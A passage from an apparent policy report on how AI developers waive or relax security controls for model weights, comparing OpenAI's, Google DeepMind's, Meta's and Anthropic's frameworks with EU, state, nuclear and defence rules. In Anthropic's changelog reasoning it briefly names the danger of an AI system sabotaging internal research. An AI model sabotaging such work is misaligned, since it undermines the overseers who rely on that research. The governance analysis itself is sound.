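If the rival has published the weights of an equally dangerous model, a thief gains little by stealing OpenAI's. But if the rival has only secured its weights badly, nobody may have stolen them yet, and weak security at OpenAI would add to the risk that someone steals a dangerous model.

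Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone steals the rival's weights and a 1% chance that someone steals OpenAI's. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one of the models gets out is

1 − 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.109, or 10.9%.

OpenAI now relaxes its security until its own chance of theft is 5%. The combined figure rises to

1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145, or 14.5%.

OpenAI is still only half as likely as its rival to lose its weights, so it meets the third condition. But the theft of a dangerous model has become a third more likely, so OpenAI ought to fail the first condition. The first condition is therefore the one that protects the public, and OpenAI alone judges whether it has been met. Several developers could also each conclude that their own relaxation adds little risk, and nobody would add up the total, as happened with the twelve waivers.

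The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it does stop OpenAI from dropping to its rival's level. But outsiders would find it hard to check, because they can't confirm that OpenAI is more secure than another developer without knowing how secure OpenAI is. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version, says that OpenAI's level of security is impossible to evaluate from principles as general as the ones it had published, and that those principles crucially lack accountability.

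Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The clause does allow this, on the conditions above. But OpenAI also commits in the framework to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate for such a model.

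OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause. Because the clause requires a public acknowledgement, this is decent evidence that OpenAI has not used it. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company was still applying the framework when it assessed Astra in August 2026, and it responded by tightening security.

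But OpenAI can take careless rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers four things, including the baseline risk from other companies' models and the safeguards on them. The group could decide that weaker protection is enough for a particular release because a rival's safeguards are poor. The framework does not attach the three conditions to that judgement, so OpenAI could reach much the same result without announcing it.

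### Google DeepMind and Meta put the comparison into the commitment

A separate escape clause is less necessary in the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks. Google DeepMind presents some of its mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry because, it argues, they do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. It also says its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. This is broader than OpenAI's clause and has no comparable list of conditions, so Google DeepMind would not have to announce that it was not adopting a mitigation or show that its safeguards were still stronger than the rival's.

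Meta defines its highest level of risk by whether a model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophic outcome. If attackers could already cause that outcome with other tools, presumably including other companies' models, Meta's model does not reach that level and the strictest safeguards do not apply. Even if a model does reach it, Meta promises to protect it against theft only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. A developer whose framework used that wording could probably run the faulty cluster without a waiver by arguing that a better storage system would cost too much.

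OpenAI and Anthropic have limited this problem for biological weapons by using fixed baselines, which a rival's new release can't change. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy used the online resources available in 2023.

### Anthropic narrows the standard, then activates it

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on 22 May. The main change in the new version was that the ASL-3 Security Standard excluded all sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders, such as an engineer working secretly for a foreign intelligence service.

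The definition depended on access and required no particular skill. Employees who had no access and could not request it were "basic" insiders, whom the standard still covered. It therefore applied to theft by a sales employee, who would find it very hard to get near the weights, but not to theft by an administrator who worked with the weights every day.

The changelog gives a reason for each of the two dangers that ASL-3 security was meant to address. The first was that people with only basic technical training might use a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic thought this would require large numbers of people to have an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a *universal jailbreak* (a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than from theft. It added that too few employees could steal the weights to affect the risk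 significantly. The second danger was that an AI system able to do the work of a junior researcher might sabotage work inside the company, which it could do without any theft.

The reason for the second danger is sound, though limited. The argument about weapons is weaker, because a single insider who posts the weights online gives everyone an unguarded model at once, and Anthropic can't recall the file the way it can patch a jailbreak. The small number of insiders makes such a leak less likely but no less harmful. Anthropic may well have been right that jailbreaks were the bigger threat in 2025, but it published no estimate of either threat.

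The changelog's point about a "relatively small number of employees" is also much weaker if "insider" includes cloud providers' staff, which is the broad reading debated in the forum. On that reading, the number may not have been so small.

Critics also objected to the timing, since Anthropic had weakened the standard about a week before declaring that it had met it. The complaint is fair as a matter of appearances, and perhaps of substance too. No public evidence shows that Anthropic would have failed the older standard, and a company about to activate a standard has an innocent reason to review it closely and correct what it thinks are mistakes. Anthropic also kept two-person approval, which helps protect against the same insiders it had excluded from the standard. But it did not state whether any of its systems would have failed under the old wording, so outsiders could only guess why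 it made the change when it did.

### SL4 becomes a recommendation to the industry

Anthropic made a much larger amendment in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates the safeguards that Anthropic plans to maintain whatever other companies do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping the ASL-3 protections. The industry recommendations include security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could significantly help expert teams create new chemical or biological weapons and for models that could automate the work of large research teams. They also include protection against insiders with the highest level of access.

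Under version 2.2, the most advanced threshold for automated research had required, "at minimum", a security standard that would protect the weights from state-level theft. Anthropic had made this commitment itself, though it had not yet worked out what the standard would contain.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem, since the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer pauses development to build safeguards and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence what happens. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. If so, it could hardly have relied on its old escape clause, which applied only when a rival had passed a threshold or was about to. Amending the policy let it relax the commitment before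 any rival had triggered the clause.

The argument applies only partly to the security of weights. SL4 would be expensive and would slow research down, and it would achieve less if a thief could steal an equally good model from a competitor. But thieves want the best model, so the further ahead a developer is, the less its rivals' poor security justifies poor security of its own.

Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Second, the US federal government had become less interested in regulating AI safety. Third, one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement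 that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

RAND's view is a good reason not to promise SL5, but a much weaker reason to move SL4, which is a step lower and which RAND did not call impossible in that remark. In Anthropic's defence, it offered the quotation to illustrate how hard the higher levels are, and under version 2.2 it had expected that its most advanced research threshold might need more than state-level protection. Anthropic also wrote that it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but decided against this because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. Such a redefinition would have been far harder for outsiders to notice.

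Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic can fall short of SL4 without anyone's permission. The company has promised that its Risk Reports will address any gaps between its own security and what it recommends to the industry. Readers may therefore learn more about how far Anthropic is from SL4 than under the old policy, although the company has not committed to a date for reaching it.

### When Anthropic would still delay

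Appendix A of version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic originally defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | Evidence that Anthropic needs | What it promises | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
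| All relevant competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it can |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

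The table has an obvious gap, because Anthropic has not promised to delay anything if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. That situation is at least as likely as the others, and the collective action argument applies most strongly to it.

Anthropic has since softened this slightly. Since version 3.1, in April 2026, it has stated explicitly that it remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it. In version 3.4, it adds that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix does not cover. These are statements of intent, so a future chief executive could still decide not to pause.

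### GovAI researchers and critics on the new policy

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund assessed the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written in their own names for the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They point out that Anthropic has reversed its starting point. It used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The difference is greatest when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because the starting point then determines which safeguards apply. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

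Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later came to accept it. They compare three options Anthropic had. The first was to keep its pledge to pause, honour it, and fall behind as a result. The second was to keep the pledge and use the escape clause later, which would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The third was to drop the pledge openly, explain why, and publish Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals to compensate. They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company won't keep. They also stress that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

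This is mostly persuasive, but the bad incentive they attribute to the escape clause remains. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that its marginal risk is low, although the board and the trust must then approve.

Williams and Freund argue that a pledge to pause made it embarrassing to deploy a model without adequate safeguards, and they doubt that admitting to unacceptable risk in a Risk Report would cause nearly as strong a reaction. They worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without copying the reports. They would also have liked more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals or board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability.

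Other critics complain that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding, and some argue that it was stronger than the company now suggests. The text of version 2.2 mostly supports them. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and wrote that it "will pause training" and "will delete model weights" in certain cases. The exception was in the seventeenth footnote, on page 13. A careful reader could have found it, but an ordinary reader would have thought the pledge was binding. Williams and Freund were less troubled, partly because of the footnote and partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

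### One faulty cluster, three public records

Suppose the invented developer has promised in a published framework that two people must approve any copying of its most capable models' weights. The framework also has a clause like OpenAI's. It is November, and the research team wants to start using the new cluster, which can't enforce the approval step until the end of February.

If the developer uses a waiver, the CISO signs W-03, a record that names the missing control, the six administrators and the end date. None of this is public. The framework's promise stays unchanged, although one cluster will not meet it for the next few months.

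To use the clause, the developer has to point to a rival, and another company released a comparable model with weaker security in October. The developer announces that it has adjusted its security requirements for models of this kind, that the other company's release has raised the baseline risk, and that its own protections remain stronger. Readers learn that security has become weaker, but the stated reason is misleading because the real cause is a storage system. The adjustment also applies to every cluster, so a team whose approval step works well may now turn it off to save time.

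If the developer amends the framework, it publishes a new version in which the two-person rule no longer applies to administrators who already have access to the weights. It explains in the changelog that the most serious threats do not depend on theft by these administrators. Outsiders can read and dispute this reasoning, but they can't tell whether the developer changed its mind about the threat or bought a storage system that can't enforce the rule.

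| What an outsider would want to know | Waiver | Escape clause | Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the developer relaxed a requirement? | Not visible | Yes | Yes, by comparing the two versions |
| Is a control missing at the moment? | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |
| What reason did the developer give? | Not visible | The rival's release | A new view of the threat |
| What happens at the end of February? | Not visible, but inside the company the waiver runs out | Nothing | Nothing |

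Of the three, the waiver protects the weights best, because it is the only one that covers a single cluster and requires someone to act by a set date. It is also the least visible. An outsider comparing developers by their published documents might think better of a company that amended its framework and gave reasons than of one that left its commitment unchanged and privately signed a waiver.

Developers could fix some of this with little effort. A company that relaxes a security requirement, whether by amendment or under a clause, could state whether any of its systems failed the old requirement on the day of the change, without naming the system. Anthropic already accepts a similar principle for its safety roadmap, where it says it will try not to make goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". If Anthropic had added such a statement to the changelog for the insider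 exclusion in May 2025, its critics would have known whether they were disputing a choice of threat model or an unmet requirement.

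## May a company accept a risk that falls mostly on other people?

A company that accepts the risk of losing its own sales records would bear much of the harm itself. If a developer accepts the risk of having its model weights stolen, it could also lose a lot, mainly its lead over competitors, but the worst harm would fall on strangers. Someone killed in an attack that a thief planned with the stolen model had no contract with the developer, may never have used its products, and couldn't have known that one cluster lacked two-person approval.

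Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an *externality*, and it can distort even an honest decision. In an invented example, waiting four months for the repair would cost the developer $50 million, while the gap adds a 1% yearly chance of theft, or about 0.33% over the four months. A theft would cost the developer $3 billion in lost business. It would cost everyone else $30 billion, an average that includes the many thefts that would do them no harm. The developer's expected loss is about $10 million, so starting the run looks like an easy choice. But outsiders' expected loss is about $100 million, so the developer should wait once their losses are counted.

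A company can accept a risk that falls mostly on other people without anyone there being reckless, if the chief executive compares only the costs that appear in the company's own accounts.

### Where could a chief executive get the authority?

A federal authorizing official also accepts risks on behalf of strangers without asking each of them. Her authority comes from the law. Congress can question her, an inspector general can investigate her, and voters can replace the government that employs her. These checks don't guarantee a good decision, as the Social Security case shows, but in that case people outside the agency had official ways to challenge what it had done.

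A chief executive's authority comes from the company's owners, through the board. The owners can give the executive only the authority they have themselves, which includes risking their own money but not endangering other people.

That argument seems to rule out too much, since airlines, chemical plants and drivers all endanger strangers without asking them. We tolerate this partly because everyone benefits from these activities and partly because the people who cause harm usually have to pay for it. Neither reason applies well to the faulty cluster. People may benefit from AI in general, but this waiver only gets them a model four months sooner. Compensation is limited because a company can't pay out more than it owns, and victims would have to prove that the attacker had used the stolen model. US law requires nuclear operators, who pose a similar problem, to carry insurance and contribute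 to a shared fund after a major accident. AI developers have no equivalent fund.

The most promising source of a company's authority to accept such a risk is therefore a public rule that sets out when it may go ahead. People disagree about how much such a rule should leave the company to decide.

### Leaving it to management

One view is that accepting a security risk is an ordinary management decision, like thousands of others companies make. The people who run the network know far more about it than any official does. A theft of the weights would also hurt the developer badly, so it already has a strong reason to protect them. This argument has considerable merit. Anthropic, for example, introduced two-person approval before any of the AI laws discussed below applied to it.

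A developer's interest in protecting a model can fade while the danger stays the same. Suppose the developer releases a much better model. The old weights lose most of their commercial value, and a manager could reasonably ask why the company still spends money on guarding them. But if the old model could help someone build a biological weapon before the release, it still can afterward. Leaving the decision to management therefore works better for a company's newest model than for models that customers have stopped paying for.

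### Accepting the risk openly

A second view is that a company may accept the risk if it discloses what it has done and takes responsibility for the result. Disclosure gives employees, customers and legislators a chance to object, and a signer who expects others to read the decision will probably think harder about it. Federal agencies have to publish a summary of each AI waiver for similar reasons.

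Disclosing a waiver tells people about a risk but doesn't let them refuse it. A customer who dislikes a developer's security can buy from someone else, but she is still exposed if the developer's model is stolen. Holding someone accountable after a theft doesn't recover the weights either. For security reasons, the public would also get only a count of open waivers or a vague description, which is rarely enough to judge whether a particular waiver was reasonable.

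Disclosure is still worth having because it can change decisions before anything goes wrong, but it gives the people at risk little say.

### Asking someone outside the company

The third view is that, above some level of severity, someone outside the company should have to approve the decision. Experts seem to favor outside scrutiny in general. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts and found that between 62% and 87%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits of models before release would effectively reduce it, and 98% thought such audits technically feasible. This supports the third view only indirectly, since an auditor who tests a model before release has a different job from an official who rules on a storage fault in the middle of training.

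Such an official might well be slow and know too little. New York's new office for overseeing frontier developers got its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Staff from the state's financial regulator were already working on the new rules, and more people were due to join. Still, an office of that size could not inspect every cluster. It would have to rely on the developer's own description of the gap, so its approval might add little except a delay and an official decision that the company could later use to deflect blame.

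An outside approver may also refuse too many waivers, because the public will blame it for a theft it allowed but hardly anyone will notice a useful project it held up. Its files would list the missing controls at every major developer, and intelligence agencies would want to steal that list nearly as much as the model weights.

These are good reasons to send very few decisions outside, but weaker reasons to send none, because the developer can always avoid the wait by keeping the weights off the cluster. A slow answer costs the company money but doesn't expose the weights. The exception is an emergency, such as an attack that the security team can stop only by switching off another control, when the company would have to act first and report afterwards.

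The first view is probably right for most gaps, and a CISO can sign those waivers alone. But that view is hard to defend for a gap that lets someone copy a complete model with very dangerous capabilities. Until regulators have enough skilled staff to approve such waivers, a reasonable compromise would be for the developer to notify a regulator confidentially before the weights go onto the cluster, and for the regulator to have a few working days to object. At least someone whose job is to protect the public would then see the decision while a refusal could still help.

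### Europe lets a developer substitute a control

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer a *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk* to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The term roughly means one of the most capable models, whose effects could spread across society. A company that intentionally or negligently breaches Article 55 can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, including by demanding information and recalling models.

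A fine of that size could change the invented developer's calculation. If its turnover were $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. Even a one-in-ten chance of paying that would have an expected cost of $60 million, more than the $50 million the developer saves by not waiting.

Article 55 does not specify which controls are adequate. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, is much more specific, but it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI signed its safety and security chapter. Meta refused, and a company that doesn't sign can show in another way that it complies with the Act. According to the Code's stated objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

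Commitment 4 of the Code concerns risk acceptance, and OpenAI's "systemic risk acceptance determination" follows its wording. A company must write down in advance how it will decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. For the main risks, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, it must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if the risks are acceptable by these criteria. If they aren't, or if the company can foresee that they soon won't be, it must add safeguards and reassess the risks before it goes ahead.

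The company is still approving its own risk, because it chooses the criteria. But choosing them in advance makes it harder to decide, a week before a training run, that whatever risk is present is acceptable. The criteria must also include a safety margin in case safeguards are bypassed or deactivated. A waived control is a deactivated safeguard, so a developer with many open waivers should leave a wider margin. The Code doesn't spell this out, and a company could easily miss it.

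Commitment 6 covers security from the start of development until the company publishes or deletes the weights. It doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can already download, which is sensible because stealing such a model would give a thief nothing new. Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must include insiders, though the signatory can apparently choose which kinds.

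An appendix lists security measures and the objective of each. A signatory may depart from a listed measure, for instance because its systems don't support it, but it must then use an alternative that achieves the same objective and can't simply sign off on the missing control. This is close to the card industry's rule on compensating controls. The Code does, however, allow a company to phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable, which leaves some room for delay early in training.

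The rule's strictness depends on how each objective is worded. For stored weights, the objective is the "prevention" of unauthorised access, and the listed measure is encryption. An alert that goes off after someone has read the unencrypted weights would not prevent that access, so it could hardly count as a substitute. For insiders and hijacked accounts, the objective is only a "reduction of the risk", and the listed measure is limiting how many people have the least restricted kind of access.

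Two-person approval isn't on the list, so the invented developer could waive it without departing from a listed measure, as long as its other controls still met its Security Goal. Its case for the waiver would be stronger if it cut the number of administrators from six to two. The case would be much stronger if the developer locked the administrators' credentials in a safe that takes two people to open, and had the second person watch whatever the first did with them. That would be clumsy, but it would offer about the same protection as the missing software.

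The company judges the substitute first and explains its judgment later to the European AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. The explanation goes into a report normally due by the time the model goes on sale, and a thief could have copied the weights months before that. In the meantime, the company must keep track of its key decisions about systemic risk and show them to the AI Office on request. A waiver for a cluster that holds a frontier model's weights is probably such a decision, so the office could ask for the waiver register at any time. At least once a year after a model goes on sale, the company must also review whether it has followed its framework. It must record each failure and the reason for it, and plan repairs if it expects further failures.

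Under Commitment 8, the company divides responsibility for these risks among its own people. The Code's suggested arrangement largely follows the three lines model, with a board committee to oversee it. The executive who monitors the risks has no explicit power to refuse a waiver, and nobody outside the company has to agree to one. The Code is therefore closest to the second view, except that the company discloses mainly to a regulator and the public gets only summaries.

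### Could an internal waiver break the law in California or New York?

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which copies much of SB 53's text, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws put their heaviest duties on large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

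Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Both laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition covers storing a model as well as using it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties" and how it uses internal governance to make sure staff carry out these practices.

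Neither law sets a minimum level of security, so a company with modest protection can comply by describing it accurately. New York requires slightly more, since the description must explain "in detail" how the company handles each subject. California's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires only a description of how the company "approaches" each one. Because both laws mention internal parties, a framework that ignored administrators would be hard to defend in either state. A procedure for granting exceptions would fit under internal governance, but neither law requires one or requires companies to say who may sign exceptions.

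The company's strongest duty is to comply with the framework it has published. An internal signature can't suspend a legal duty, so whether a waiver puts the company in breach depends almost entirely on what the company promised in the framework. The three invented promises below show how the answer might change for waiver W-03, which lets the cluster run without two-person approval until the end of February.

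| Promise in the published framework | Does W-03 break it? |
|---|---|
| "Two people approve every copy of the weights." | Almost certainly |
| "We protect the weights with measures such as multi-party approval." | Arguable, since the other clusters still have it |
| "Two people approve every copy, unless the CISO grants a written exception of at most 120 days with compensating controls." | No, if W-03 meets those terms |

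A careful lawyer would probably recommend the third wording. It would also be better for the public than the second, because readers would learn that exceptions exist, who grants them and how long they last. But a company could write the exception so broadly that it covers everything.

The waiver can also make other statements unlawful. Both states prohibit large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks. If the developer in the first row announces in December that two people approve every copy, the statement is false, and W-03 proves that somebody senior knew. The laws excuse statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, but the developer would find it difficult to use that defence if its chief executive had seen the waiver.

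This could tempt a company to stop putting waivers in writing, a worry security executives also raised about the SolarWinds case. That would be a poor strategy, because an unrecorded gap breaks the promise just as much. Penalties also depend on how serious the violation is, and a developer has a much better argument for leniency if it can show a dated waiver, working substitutes and a repair plan.

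The company could instead amend its framework, which both laws make fairly easy. It must publish a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. It could apparently remove the two-person rule in November, load the weights the same day and tell the public in December. The laws encourage developers to keep their commitments, but they also give them a reason to commit to less.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2025). New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even if the invented developer were certain to be fined $1 million, its cost of going ahead would rise from $10 million to $11 million, still far below the $50 million cost of waiting, and the publicity might worry it more than the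 fine.

People who are harmed get little direct help from either law. New York's act expressly gives them no right to sue under it, although they keep their rights under other laws. The theft of weights is also not by itself a "critical safety incident" that a developer must report to the state. It counts only if it leads to death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A developer in California that lost its weights through a waived control might therefore have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state until the theft caused such harm. Under the European code, a developer must report the theft within five days of knowing or reasonably suspecting that it happened.

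Regulators may be most likely to hear of a waiver from employees. California forbids developers to punish employees for telling the attorney general that the company has broken the law, if their job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. A security engineer who thinks that W-03 contradicts the published framework could report it either way. The six administrators might not qualify for this protection if managing that risk isn't part of their job, though other whistleblower laws could still cover them.

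New York is building more capacity for oversight. Its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the state's oversight office review developers' frameworks. Illinois will go further and require outside audits. The New York office may also write rules that require additional reporting. It could probably use this power to make developers report how many open waivers they have for weight security, without a new law.

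### Nuclear plants have to ask

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is stricter about security at nuclear power plants, where a successful attack could also harm many people who had no say in accepting the risk. A plant operator that wants an exemption from a physical security rule must apply to the commission, and even the operator's chief executive can't grant one. Under the general exemption rule, the commission may approve an exemption only if it is lawful, will not endanger life, property or national security, and is otherwise in the public interest. Saving the operator money would not be enough by itself.

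A case from 2010 closely resembles the faulty cluster. The commission had tightened its physical security rules the year before and given existing plants until 31 March 2010 to comply. Some operators could not finish the building work in time and applied for exemptions from the deadline. The commission granted later dates for particular requirements and published notices of its decisions, while withholding details that could have helped an attacker. The exemptions were much like good waivers, with a named gap and a fixed end date, except that the commission approved them and gained nothing from the delay.

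When equipment such as a camera or an alarm fails, operators can act without waiting for the commission. The plant must put a compensating measure in place within a set time, and the measure must protect the plant as well as the broken equipment did. For example, an operator can post a guard at a door whose alarm has failed until it repairs the alarm. In an emergency, an operator can also suspend a security measure if public safety immediately requires it and no adequate alternative is apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the suspension, and the plant must report it and restore the measure as soon as conditions allow.

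The nuclear system has drawbacks. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to overhaul its regulations and decide on new reactors within fixed deadlines, arguing that it had become too slow and too averse to risk. The exemption rules described here predate that overhaul. The commission also had decades to build a staff of specialists, and it supervises fairly few plants, which change slowly. An AI developer, by contrast, may add a cluster every few months, and nobody has yet agreed on a binding list of controls for such clusters.

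A regulator could adopt the nuclear rule on substitute controls without copying the whole system. A nuclear operator may replace a control on its own authority if the substitute protects the plant equally well. Outside an emergency, it needs permission only if the substitute would protect the plant less well. Under that rule, the hypothetical developer could start its training run next week if it locked the credentials in the two-person safe. It would have to persuade someone outside the company before relying instead on an alert and an engineer who might be asleep.

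## How could an outside auditor check a developer's waivers?

An auditor has to decide how to score a waived control before testing anything at the invented developer. Suppose the policy contains 40 controls that protect the model weights, and the auditor finds 34 working and 6 waived, with a valid signature and an end date on each waiver. The developer scores 100% if waived controls count as met and 85% (34 out of 40) if they count as unmet. The auditor could also exclude the six as "not applicable", which again gives 100% (34 out of 34).

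Only the 85% matters to a thief, because it measures the state of the machines. The 100% measures how well the developer followed its own procedure for gaps, which is also worth knowing, but a customer who sees "100%" will almost certainly think the controls work.

Either rule also creates a bad incentive. If waived controls count as met, a team can raise its score by requesting a waiver instead of making a repair. If they count as unmet, a team that documents a gap scores no better than one that doesn't report it, so documenting gaps seems pointless. The auditor would do better to report waived controls separately, as 34 working, 6 waived, and none missing without a waiver. A gap without a waiver should count most heavily against the developer. The auditor could fairly count a waived control as working if tests show that its substitute protects the weights equally well.

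### What counts as "met" for US defence contractors

The US Defense Department faced the same scoring problem in its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme that checks how well contractors protect sensitive government information. Its middle level has 110 security requirements. Under the *CMMC Scoring Methodology* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, an assessor marks each requirement met, not met or not applicable, and there is no "waived" category.

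| Kind of gap | What the contractor needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enduring exception: full compliance isn't feasible | A description, with any mitigations, in its system security plan | Met |
| Temporary deficiency: a fix is available or under way | A plan of action with reviews and evidence of progress | Met |
| Alternative security measure | A ruling by the department's chief information officer that it is equally effective, and no change in the environment since | Met |
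| Requirement not implemented | A dated plan of action and milestones | Not met |

The eCFR's *Acronyms and definitions* lists medical devices and test equipment as examples of enduring exceptions. It makes sense not to fail a contractor because a twenty-year-old test machine can't run modern security software. But the definition doesn't require an end date or a plan to fix the problem, and it names no approver. Because the scoring rule requires only "any" mitigations, a contractor with none could apparently still have the requirement marked as met.

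The main limit is that compliance must be infeasible. The invented cluster would not qualify, since the engineers can add two-person approval in four months. The developer might call the gap a temporary deficiency instead. That category generally excludes a requirement that the contractor is still putting in place for the first time, but it allows for problems that a roll-out reveals on a "very limited subset of equipment". The developer could argue that the approval step works everywhere except on one cluster, but an assessor could reasonably reply that a cluster full of model weights is not a very limited subset. If the assessor's view prevailed, the requirement would be unmet and the developer would have 180 days to finish the repair.

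The same cluster could pass or fail a CMMC assessment depending on how the assessor interprets one phrase. The rule on alternative measures is a better precedent for AI developers because someone outside the company judges whether the substitute is good enough, and that judgment no longer applies if the environment changes.

CMMC's scoring also reflects severity better than a simple percentage does. For each unmet requirement at the middle level, the assessor subtracts five, three or one points depending on how much damage the gap could do. Suppose ten of the invented developer's 40 controls were worth five points, ten were worth three and twenty were worth one, for a total of 100. If waived controls counted as unmet, six waivers for one-point controls would give the developer a score of 94, and six for five-point controls would give it 70, but the simple percentage would be 85% in both cases.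 CMMC's method still wouldn't account for the danger of waiving two controls that back each other up.

Outside checks under CMMC are on hold. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended the programme's second phase on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to start. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that contracting officers were told in a September memo to remove requirements for third-party assessments but keep those for self-assessments. Cost was a large part of contractors' complaints. A five-person company told Congress that it had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside assessor and any necessary fixes. For now, many contractors decide for themselves whether their exceptions count as met.

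Contractors that assess their own security have a reason to be honest. In November 2026, the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two related aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that they had claimed payment while lacking required controls and security plans, and had submitted inaccurate self-assessments. It did not allege a specific breach. No court established these allegations, but the settlement suggests that lacking a required document can cost a contractor more than documenting a gap in its controls.

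### Why SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates can omit a waiver

Business customers often ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report, which an independent accountant writes under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In the more thorough version, called Type 2, the accountant tests the supplier's controls over a period of months and lists the results. In these reports, an "exception" is a failed test, such as two access requests out of 25 that nobody approved. The accountant can still give a clean opinion if the failures don't prevent the supplier from meeting the criteria overall, so a careful customer reads the list of tests as well as the opinion.

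Such a report can omit a waiver because the company writes the description of its own controls. If the description is "two people approve every copy of the weights", the faulty cluster fails. If it adds "unless the CISO grants an exception", waiver W-03 may be enough for the cluster to pass. The company can also leave the cluster outside the report's scope.

A customer learns even less from an ISO 27001 certificate, because it certifies the company's system for managing risk. The auditor checks whether the company assesses its risks, assigns them owners and carries out its decisions. When a risk owner properly accepts a risk, the system is working as intended, so the auditor has no fault to report. A gap that nobody had accepted could be a fault, and a serious fault can delay the certificate. A customer who asks for the statement of applicability will learn which controls the company has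 chosen, but probably not that one of them will be missing from a particular cluster until February.

### An audit designed for waivers

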